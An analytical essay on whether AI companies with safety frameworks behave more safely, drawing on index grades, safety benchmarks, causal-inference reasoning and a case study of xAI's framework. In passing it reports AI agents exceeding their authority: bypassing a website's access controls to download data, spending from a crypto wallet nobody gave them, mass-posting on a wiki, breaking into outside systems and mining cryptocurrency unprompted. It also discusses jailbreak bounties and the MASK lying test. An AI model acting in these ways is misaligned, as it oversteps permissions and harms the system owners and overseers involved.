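OpenAI gave early access to GPT-5.5 to the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and to three specialist organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only one outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model's hacking skills and looked for misaligned behaviour. Google DeepMind named three outside testers, Meta named eight and xAI named none. Z.ai said in the survey that it had not commissioned any outside testing, and the Institute found no public mention of it at the other non-adopters.

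These outside testers are only partly independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave theirs at most three weeks of continuous access. Both companies offer to pay testers, though they say payment never depends on the results, and both have the final say over what their own reports include. OpenAI also acknowledged that outsiders finished testing only after many of its own staff had begun using the model. If using the model inside the company is dangerous, such tests come too late to prevent that exposure.

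#### Bug bounties

Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets a model to answer harmful questions it should refuse. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological test questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for a range of AI flaws, including those that let an attacker make a model take harmful actions.

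The other two programmes are narrower. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security holes and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour. The Institute praises Meta in its summary for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its evidence sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security. So only three of the five adopters clearly pay people to find the kind of failure that safety frameworks address.

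The two groups are the same on the last two rows of the table. Anthropic ran controlled trials to see whether an earlier model, Opus 4.6, helped people with dangerous biology, but did not repeat them for Opus 4.7. None of the nine companies commissioned outsiders to check that its evaluations were accurate and well designed. Both are among the more expensive and intrusive forms of testing, and no company does either routinely, even with a framework.

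### How the models behave

Benchmarks offer a check on all this because outsiders can run them whether or not a company publishes anything. The Institute collected results from three that are especially useful here:

- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford, combines five tests of matters such as social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.
- **AIR-Bench**, which Stanford also hosts, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
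- **The Center for AI Safety dashboard** averages six tests, including ones on dangerous virology questions and honesty under pressure. Lower is safer.

| Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Dashboard (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| **Adopters' mean** | **0.92** | **0.83** | **45.5** |
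| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |
| **Non-adopters' mean** | **0.82** | **0.75** | **60.1** |

Meta is missing because the Institute had no results for its flagship model, Muse Spark. Adopters are ahead on all three averages, but Alibaba has the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench. Google DeepMind does worse than both Alibaba and Z.ai on the dashboard.

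Adopters lead on AIR-Bench only because Mistral, a non-adopter, scores low. Without Mistral, the non-adopters' average rises from 0.75 to 0.86, above the adopters' 0.83. Adopters still lead on the other two benchmarks without Mistral, by 0.92 to 0.86 on the first and 45.5 to 57.0 on the second, where lower scores are better. On a fourth benchmark, TrustLLM, the groups score almost the same. Adopters average 0.59 and non-adopters 0.56, or 0.58 without Mistral.

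Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, because businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to treating Mistral's benchmark scores as a measure of every product built on its models, but it is a weaker defence of the models themselves, since anyone who downloads one can use it without added controls.

A model can also score high on AIR-Bench by refusing too much. Every prompt is a request that a model ought to refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, part of HELM Safety, checks whether a model balances caution against helpfulness. Z.ai's model scored 0.46 on it, the lowest of the eight, while Mistral's scored 0.94. Z.ai's lead on AIR-Bench may therefore partly reflect a model that refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

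Some of the published averages are unreliable. Google DeepMind's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out its score of 0.00 on a test of social bias, although the other companies' averages include that test. A zero looks more like a failed test run than a real result, so leaving it out may be sensible. Including it would lower Google DeepMind's average to 0.70 and cut the gap between the groups from 0.10 to 0.06. Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must be wrong, because it is lower than all four of its component scores. The correct figure would be between 0.81 and 0.85, and adopters would still score lower than non-adopters when Mistral is excluded. Alibaba's dashboard average of 56.3 omits a test of whether attackers can hijack a model acting as an agent. The other three non-adopters did badly on that test, so including it would probably lower Alibaba's average.

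### Could the gap be luck?

With only nine companies, a gap could appear even if frameworks had nothing to do with safety. A permutation test measures how unusual the observed gap would be in that case. It keeps every company's score fixed, assigns the label "adopter" in every possible way, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

There are 126 ways to choose five adopters from nine companies:

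$$\binom{9}{5} = \frac{9!}{5!\,4!} = 126$$

Because the nine scores add up to a fixed total, a lower combined score for the four non-adopters means a larger gap. The real non-adopters' scores add up to 2.55. Only two other sets of four have a lower total: Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI with either Alibaba (2.32) or Z.ai (2.33). So 3 of the 126 possible groupings (2.4%), including the real one, give a gap at least this large. A researcher with no prior view about which group would do better should also count the three groupings with a gap at least as large in the other direction, which raises the figure to 4.8%.

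The same test works on the other measures. The benchmarks have 70 possible groupings because they cover only eight companies, four in each group.

| Measure | Gap in adopters' favour | Groupings with a gap at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment grade | 1.78 | 1 of 126 (0.8%) |
| Overall score | 1.15 | 3 of 126 (2.4%) |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | 14.6 | 3 of 70 (4.3%) |
| HELM Safety | 0.10 | 7 of 70 (10%) |
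| Current Harms grade | 0.46 | 31 of 126 (25%) |
| AIR-Bench | 0.09 | 28 of 70 (40%) |

The Risk Assessment result is as strong as a comparison of nine companies can produce. Arbitrary labels would often produce a gap like the one on AIR-Bench. The HELM Safety result falls in between, but it depends on whether Google DeepMind's zero counts. If it does, 17 of the 70 groupings give a gap as large as the real one.

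The test treats every grouping of companies as equally likely, as if frameworks had been assigned at random. Companies chose whether to adopt them, so this assumption may not hold. The result makes it hard to dismiss the overall gap as a coincidence, but it can't show that frameworks caused it.

### Do the measures favour adopters?

One of the six domains, Safety Frameworks, grades the frameworks themselves, so a company without one is bound to do badly there. Part of the overall gap therefore exists by definition, but excluding that domain from each company's average only reduces the gap from 1.15 to about 1.06. Some overlap remains in the Information Sharing domain, where companies get credit for signing the Seoul commitments and for answering the Institute's survey. Four of the five adopters answered the survey, compared with one of the four non-adopters.

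Non-disclosure is a much bigger problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Most of the non-adopters' entries on the Risk Assessment sheet are "Not Mentioned", and the reviewers graded these as Fs. If all nine companies had run exactly the same tests and only the five adopters had published the results, the sheet would look much as it does now.

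Some safety testing may go unpublished. According to the sheet, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations. This implies that Z.ai ran such evaluations, but the company gave no details of what they covered. Chinese rules also require safety assessments before some AI services launch, and companies can satisfy a regulator without publishing anything. The national rules don't explicitly cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, so these assessments may not resemble the adopters' tests.

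A framework may therefore have changed what companies publish more than what they test. That would still be useful, because outsiders can criticise a published test and compare it with those of other companies. But the Risk Assessment grades can't show whether a company tests more or only publishes more. The benchmarks avoid this problem, and they show smaller and less consistent gaps between the two groups. The comparison is imperfect, since a company could release a model that refuses harmful requests well without ever testing it for dangerous capabilities. Still, the benchmark results are a reason to doubt that adopters are as far ahead in practice as the Risk Assessment grades suggest.

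#### Why incident counts can point the wrong way

Counting accidents might seem a better way to compare companies than grading their safety documents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from the wallet to finish a task.

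In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. None of the four non-adopters appears to keep a public record like OpenAI's. A simple count of disclosed incidents would therefore make the two highest-scoring companies in the Index look the most dangerous.

The number of incidents that a company reports depends on three things:

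$$R = N \times d \times p$$

Here $N$ is the number of incidents that happen, $d$ is the share the company detects, and $p$ is the share of detected incidents it publishes. Suppose a careful company has 20 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes all the ones it detects, so it reports 16. A careless company has 100 incidents, detects 20% of them and publishes 10% of those. It reports 2, an eighth as many as the careful company, despite having five times as many incidents.

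A safety framework could plausibly affect all three. If it leads a company to monitor its models more closely and to be more open about the results, then $d$ and $p$ rise, and the reported number can go up while the real number falls. For example, the four cases OpenAI added in October all took place in June, but it did not learn of three of them until August or September. A company with weaker monitoring might never have found those three.

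Even OpenAI's safety disclosures are incomplete. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and said it was "past time for us to define standards" for reporting such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. Eleven days later, it published six reports under a new disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

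These are OpenAI's own categories, and other companies may define theirs differently. It is also unclear how to count incidents, since the 17,000 wiki posts could be one incident or thousands. Developers without safety frameworks sometimes disclose incidents too. Alibaba researchers, for example, described in a paper how one of their agents diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to.

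Counts of incidents discovered by outsiders depend less on a company's openness, but they are biased toward widely used products, because journalists, lawyers and researchers focus mostly on those. The Institute's incident list for OpenAI includes several deaths and violent crimes in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, while its entry for Mistral contains only a theft of source code. A popular chatbot will feature in more lawsuits than an obscure one even if the two are equally safe. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per user or per hour of use, and an estimate of how many incidents each company misses.

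## Why can the gap not be read as the effect of frameworks?

In the 2026 Index, the five adopters outscored the four non-adopters by 1.15 points. Selection bias is the part of that gap that would exist even if no company had written a framework.

### Splitting the gap in two

Write $Z=1$ for adopters and $Z=0$ for non-adopters, and let $Y$ be a firm's observed conduct, measured by something like an Index score. As before, $Y(1)$ is its conduct with a framework and $Y(0)$ its conduct without one. The symbol $E[\,\cdot \mid Z=1]$ means the average over adopters. Then

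$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid Z=1]}_{\text{effect on adopters}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid Z=1]-E[Y(0)\mid Z=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

The effect on adopters is how much better they behave than they would have without frameworks. Selection bias is how much better adopters would have behaved than non-adopters if neither group had frameworks.

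The equation is always true because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same quantity, $E[Y(0)\mid Z=1]$. This quantity is what the adopters' average conduct would have been without frameworks, and it is the only one we can't observe. A higher guess for it raises the estimated selection bias and lowers the estimated effect by the same amount.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the observed gap the "prima facie" effect, meaning the effect at first sight. Without random assignment, selection bias can be arbitrarily large if the outcome has no upper or lower limit.

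Index scores run from 0 to 4.3, which does little to narrow the possible effect of frameworks. The adopters averaged 1.78. Without frameworks they could in principle have averaged anything from 0 to 4.3, so the effect on them could be anything from an improvement of 1.78 points to a loss of 2.52. Most of that range is implausible, but ruling any of it out requires an assumption about how these companies would have behaved without frameworks, and that can't be derived from the scores.

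The direction of the bias is easier to judge than its size. According to *Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments* (2020), the bias depends on how each unit's chance of treatment varies with the outcome it would have had without treatment. The expected bias would be zero if every developer had been equally likely to adopt a framework. If developers that would have been careful anyway were more likely to adopt one, the bias is positive and the gap overstates the effect.

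### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine developers are each scored out of ten for safe conduct. Every developer starts with 2 points. A strong safety culture adds 5 points and a framework adds 0.5. Four of the five adopters have a strong culture, and none of the four non-adopters does.

| Type of company | Number | Score without a framework | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
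| Adopter with a strong culture | 4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Adopter without one | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Non-adopter | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The adopters average 6.5 and the non-adopters 2, a gap of 4.5. Without frameworks the adopters would still have averaged 6, so selection bias accounts for 4 points and frameworks for 0.5. Attributing the whole gap to frameworks would overstate their effect ninefold.

A researcher who knew which companies had a strong safety culture could compare only those without one. Among these, the adopter scores 2.5 and the non-adopters score 2, and the difference of 0.5 is the true effect of the framework. This comparison is hard to make for real companies because safety culture is difficult to measure from outside. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its Index may undervalue safety culture for that reason.

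Even a perfect measure of culture would not be enough if frameworks work better at some companies than at others. Suppose a framework adds 0.625 points at a company with a strong culture and nothing elsewhere. The average effect on adopters is still 0.5 and the gap is still 4.5, but the adopter without a strong culture scores the same as the non-adopters, so the researcher would conclude that frameworks do nothing. To see the effect, the researcher would need to compare the other adopters with a non-adopter that has a strong culture, and this example has none.

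### What else the adopters have in common

Safety culture is a broad label, and several more specific differences between developers could produce the same bias.

The beliefs of founders and chief executives probably matter most. A leader who expects AI to become dangerous is more likely to approve a framework and to pay for testing. The Institute found Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of advanced AI, and Mistral has neither a public framework nor published tests for dangerous capabilities. But leaders' public statements are an imperfect guide, since the Institute's reviewers saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk say and what Google and xAI do. One of the Index's indicators is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a chief executive who states such beliefs can raise a company's score even if the company tests nothing.

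Money and staff make both frameworks and testing easier. A developer needs specialists to write a serious policy on biological weapons, and the same people can design the tests. However, money is clearly not enough to produce a framework, since Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies and does not have one.

A developer with the most capable models has more to test for and more reason to adopt a framework, because it will be the first to reach the thresholds. When the Institute chose companies for the 2026 Index, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard it used, but the Institute included DeepSeek because it continued to invest in advanced research. A company in that position can reason that stronger models are already available, so its own adds little danger. DeepSeek later used similar reasoning in its policy, which sorts models by how they compare with existing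 ones. More capable agents can also do more damage when they misbehave, so on measures of actual harm, the difference in capability would make frameworks look less effective than they are.

Business customers are a weaker explanation for the gap. A bank that builds a product on a company's model may want written evidence that the model is safe, which would encourage the company to test more and publish a safety policy. But Mistral also sells to businesses and has not published one.

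The release of model weights could be an important confounder. All four non-adopters have released the weights of some of their models. A typical framework relies on safeguards such as filtering requests and preventing theft of the weights, which do little for a model that anyone can run privately. Such a framework is therefore more restrictive and less useful for a company whose business depends on open release. Open release also affects the conduct the Index measures, since one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training.

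Except for capability's effect on harms, all of these differences probably widen the gap in the adopters' favour. Statisticians often handle confounders by comparing units that match on everything measured. The economist Robert LaLonde tested this approach in 1986 on a job-training programme whose true effect was known from a randomised experiment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports that many of the standard methods gave quite different answers from the experiment, although a later team came close with better methods. That team had far more people to compare than there are AI developers. If each of the five differences above is a yes or no, there are 32 possible kinds of company, but the Index covers only nine companies.

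Adopting a framework may also cause some of these differences. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy led to "more aggressive capacity building for security". If a framework leads a company to hire security staff, comparing only companies with equally large security teams would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. To avoid this, the researcher would need to measure staff numbers before adoption.

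### Country and framework status coincide

Four of the five adopters in the Index are American, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, is based in London and has an American owner. Of the four non-adopters, three are Chinese and one is French. Grouping the companies as "American or British" and "Chinese or French" would therefore produce the same 1.15-point gap, and no statistical adjustment to these nine scores can separate the effect of country from the effect of adopting a framework.

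Comparing companies within each country would avoid this, but the Index includes no American company without a framework and, when the Institute gathered its evidence, included no Chinese or French company with one. Outside the Index, adoption is less tied to country. Canada's Cohere and G42 in the United Arab Emirates both have frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one from the South Korean company Naver, but the Institute doesn't grade any of these three. The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted a framework in December 2026, which is too recent to show whether its conduct changes.

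Legal differences are among the most important differences between the developers' countries. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Reviewers look for much the same information when they grade Risk Assessment, where the gap between the groups was widest. The law can't explain all of that gap, because xAI published its report on Grok 4.1 in November 2025, before the requirement took effect. But the law had already passed by then, so an American company had good reason to start preparing.

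Chinese companies face different expectations. The Institute calls a fair comparison between Chinese and American developers "challenging" because American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies also look to draft rules and government standards. It says this difference may partly explain why voluntary pledges are scarce in China. A missing framework could therefore be weaker evidence of carelessness at Alibaba than at an American company.

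Country can't explain all the differences either. Anthropic and xAI are both American but score very differently. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three different countries. So nationality and the mere existence of a framework leave large differences in conduct unexplained.

### Sixteen companies that made the same pledge

The best-documented parallel to this problem involves eight earlier voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House, including to test their models, protect model weights and report on safety. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

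Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company includes its AI systems in its bug bounty programme. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

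| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, that would happen about one time in 8,008, so chance is a poor explanation.

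The two comparisons in the table overlap heavily because the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are all the July signers except Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7%, below the average for the September signers. This suggests that signing early did little by itself and that the high scores came from something the other six companies shared, though Inflection is only one case.

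All sixteen companies made essentially the same pledge, so a difference in what they signed can't explain a gap of 24 or 34 points. Wang and colleagues doubted that the gap arose because the July signers had had longer to publish evidence, since both groups had had more than 15 months. They suspected instead that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, but they had no scores from before July 2023 to check this. The pledge may also have changed some companies much more than others.

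The scores partly support their suspicion. Meta and Amazon both published safety frameworks in 2025, and each scored 66.7% on evidence that predates both frameworks. That is below the 80% average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had frameworks, but far above the September signers' 44.6%. So Meta and Amazon were ahead of most other signatories before they had frameworks of their own that could explain any of the lead.

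The pattern also resembles the one in the Index. On Wang and colleagues' three indicators for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), the six Forum members earned 12 of 18 possible points, while the other ten companies earned 5 of 30. On bug bounties, the members earned 9 of 12 points and the others 2 of 20. Differences in outside testing and bug bounties, which also separated adopters from non-adopters in 2026, can therefore be large even among companies that have made identical promises.

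The size of the White House gap shouldn't be carried over to safety frameworks. The September signers include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose businesses are quite different from OpenAI's, and some of the commitments barely apply to companies that largely don't develop models. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they made no audio or image models that would need it. The study also had no comparison group of companies that had declined to sign, so it can't show what signing achieved. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment and whether it differed from what they would have done without the commitment.

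### When the practice comes first

Good conduct can also lead a company to adopt a framework directly, without a third factor that causes both. A company that already tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons can write those tests down and call the document a framework without changing what it does. This reverse causation widens the gap, because the companies with the most to write down become adopters. It is part of the selection bias in the equation.

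Companies have good reasons to write frameworks this way, since promising to continue an existing practice takes little extra effort and carries almost no risk of public failure. Karnofsky similarly observes that regulators find it much easier to require practices that developers already carry out than ones nobody has tried. Laws modelled on existing frameworks may therefore have the same weakness.

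Anthropic's policy shows how a framework can both influence a company's practices and be influenced by them. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy had set these protections as a target before Anthropic had built them, and Karnofsky says the target was a large part of why the company succeeded. The February 2026 version commits Anthropic to maintaining at least the same protections when models reach the relevant thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The protections were in place by then, so that commitment describes what Anthropic was already doing. According to GovAI, more demanding security standards, which Anthropic had not met, now appear as recommendations for the whole industry.

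Anthropic's 2023 policy set a target that came before the practice. Someone who compared only the 2026 policy with the company's conduct would miss this, find a close match, and might conclude that the company just writes down what it does. A list of current frameworks and practices leaves out the dates needed to tell which came first.

A careless company might also publish a framework in response to a scandal or an approaching deadline, which would lower the adopters' average and narrow the gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the first twelve or so frameworks in 2025, after the Seoul commitments had set a deadline. If outside pressure brought some less careful companies into the group, selection bias is probably smaller among all adopters than among the first three.

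### Spillovers

*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) states that the equation requires each unit's outcomes with and without treatment to be well defined, and that it rules out spillovers between units. It is doubtful that these outcomes are well defined when the treatment includes frameworks as different as Anthropic's and Cohere's. It is also doubtful that one developer's framework has no effect on other developers' outcomes.

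Frameworks were meant to influence other companies from the start. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it hoped to provide "a prototype for other companies", and GovAI reports that many of the eleven companies that followed modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic has since promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. A rival's better protections could then lead Anthropic to improve its own, and someone studying Anthropic alone would credit its framework with the improvement.

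We can see how spillovers affect the gap by supposing that, in the example of the invented companies, frameworks also move some scores by 0.3 points through their influence on others.

| What happens | Adopters' average | Non-adopters' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company has a framework | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Frameworks affect only the companies that write them | 6.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Non-adopters also copy the adopters' tests | 6.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
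| Adopters also learn from one another | 6.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Non-adopters cut corners to overtake the adopters | 6.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

When non-adopters copy tests, a researcher who somehow knew the selection bias was 4 points would subtract it from the gap and find an effect of only 0.2. The last two rows have the same gap, but in one, frameworks have made the industry safer than their direct effect alone would, and in the other, they have made the non-adopters more dangerous.

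The best evidence of copying is of adopters copying each other. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all use the same virology troubleshooting test, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI all use Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with the kind of physical laboratory work a biological attack would need. Such sharing would widen the gap. Apart from Z.ai's use of CyberGym, there is little evidence of non-adopters copying the adopters' tests.

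People also carry practices between organisations. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. A safety researcher who left an adopter for a non-adopter would bring her expertise with her, narrowing the gap. Frameworks could also widen the gap by attracting careful staff away from companies without them, even though the industry as a whole would employ the same people.

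The idea that non-adopters would cut corners goes back to METR's 2023 proposal, which raised the possibility that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones kept going. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. No adopter has yet paused long enough to test this properly.

One company's retreat can also spread to others. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting any of the new reporting it introduced. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If adopters weaken their protections together, the gap between them and non-adopters will shrink, even though each adopter may still be safer than it would have been without a framework.

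### Selection does not make the effect zero

The frameworks could have had an effect even if the adopters were already careful. Selection bias of 1 point in the Index would leave an effect on adopters of about 0.15, and bias of 0.5 would leave 0.65. The bias could even be negative if the developers under the most commercial pressure were the most likely to adopt, and the gap would then understate the effect. I think this is unlikely for the first three adopters, but I can't rule it out from the scores. A sceptic who says that Anthropic would have done the same without a policy needs evidence for that claim as much as the policy's defenders need it for theirs.

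Karnofsky offers the most direct evidence that the effect is above zero. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without "something very much like the RSP", its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says researchers prioritized the filters that provide this protection largely because the policy created pressure for them. Other teams had to fit the filters into the company's products, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Someone also had to decide which customers could have exemptions and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. These teams had different managers and different views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some of them would have treated the work as important, and the protection would have been weak.

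This testimony comes from someone who helped develop the idea of such policies and whose main job was to work on Anthropic's, so he has an obvious interest in their success. Nobody can check his account by observing what would have happened in 2024 without the policy. But he also criticises the policy, doubting whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received and worrying that the focus on protecting model weights distracted from more ordinary security. His account also includes a specific mechanism, coordination between departments, which other employees could confirm or dispute.

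If he is right, the effect on Anthropic is positive, but that doesn't settle what a framework would do for a non-adopter. Karnofsky himself expects little or no effect at a company that has no real interest in reducing risk and made its commitments to look good. For the effect on non-adopters, the bias in the observed gap is a different quantity:

$$E[Y(1)\mid Z=1]-E[Y(1)\mid Z=0]$$

Companies that chose to adopt safety frameworks might still behave differently from the others even if every company had one. If frameworks work mainly by helping people who already care about safety to coordinate, this difference could be even larger than the one that would exist if no company had a framework. A legislator deciding whether to require a framework from a company like Mistral would then learn rather little from Anthropic's success with its filters.

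## What happened when xAI and Meta adopted late?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks before any deadline required one, so a strong safety culture could explain both their frameworks and their careful testing. xAI and Meta published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. If they published because of outside pressure, it would be harder to attribute a later improvement in their conduct to an existing safety culture.

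### Did outside pressure make them adopt?

The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline prompted xAI and Meta to publish their frameworks, because both did so just as it arrived. Neither had followed Anthropic's example in the seventeen months since its first framework. Some of Meta's most prominent people had also dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had done so repeatedly.

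xAI is a harder case, because its founder has been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. He founded xAI the same month.

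xAI was not among the first companies to write a safety framework, even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, had warned about the dangers of AI. It also did not join the voluntary commitments that other developers made to the White House, though it was only four months old when the first companies signed. This suggests that a chief executive's beliefs are not enough to create a safety culture. Musk probably believes his warnings, but they are poor evidence of how xAI tests and releases its models.

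Even if outside pressure explains both adoptions, the comparison is still confounded, by that pressure instead of by safety culture. A company that fears embarrassment or a fine may respond by publishing a framework, running more tests and writing longer reports. Its conduct would then improve around the time of adoption even if the framework had no effect.

### Grok 4 and the August framework

In its February draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, but it had not released one by the end of May. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a system card.

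Nolan reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but Hendrycks gave no results. If he is right, some of what looks like new testing after adoption was only new publication. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". OpenAI and Google had also released models before their safety reports were ready, but most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their strongest models.

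That month an earlier version of Grok also publicly praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised. Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had adjusted the model's instructions in response.

On 20 August, xAI published its final framework and its first model card, which was for Grok 4. The framework can hardly have caused the card, since both appeared on the same day, more than a month after the model's release. The criticism in July is a more likely cause of both.

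In the framework, xAI said it used AI-powered filters to stop its models from helping with certain steps in making biological and chemical weapons. The following week, outside observers found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon. About two weeks after publication, it no longer did. This is the best sign in xAI's early record that publishing a framework changed something, because outsiders could check a specific public claim and the protection began to work soon after they did. However, xAI may already have been switching the filters on, and it published no tests of how well they held up against determined users.

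Other claims by xAI were shaky. It said its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. The same day, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of user conversations with Grok, and a week later Musk said an engineer had taken its entire code repository. The first version of the Grok 4 model card credited the UK's AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking skills. Within two days, xAI removed the institute's name without explanation but kept the conclusion that Grok 4 was less skilled than a human professional.

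### A limit on lying

The framework that xAI (2025) published in August allows the company to deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lies on fewer than half of the questions in a test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks a question in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie, such as a job in advertising, and then asks about the same fact neutrally. If the model's answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, it has lied.

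xAI uses this as its test for loss of control, and it is a poor one. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is being obedient, which is quite different from pursuing aims of its own. A model that did have hidden aims could answer every MASK question honestly.

The limit is also generous. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model could pass by lying 45% of the time, evading or refusing 40%, and telling the truth only 15%. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, so xAI set a limit that its flagship model already met.

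xAI exceeded the limit almost immediately. The week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in the model card. It did not acknowledge there that this was over the limit. It argued instead that the model was less capable than Grok 4 of helping with dangerous tasks, and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

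Those may be fair reasons not to worry much about this model. But the limit has no exception for coding models, and it is odd to exempt an AI agent that writes and runs code from a rule about loss of control. xAI could have cited a different passage, which allows that the benefits of a release may "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Under that clause, no test result could block a release by itself.

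xAI may have broken its framework, or it may have used discretion it had given itself. Either way, the framework had no visible effect on the release. A framework has its clearest opportunity to matter when a model fails its developer's own test, because the developer then has to delay, retrain or at least explain the exception. xAI announced no delay or retraining, and its explanation did not mention the limit.

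### Three frameworks in under a year

xAI has rewritten its framework twice since August 2025, each time with a legal regime in view.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or code it follows | None named | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
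| Limit on answers to restricted questions | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | None given |
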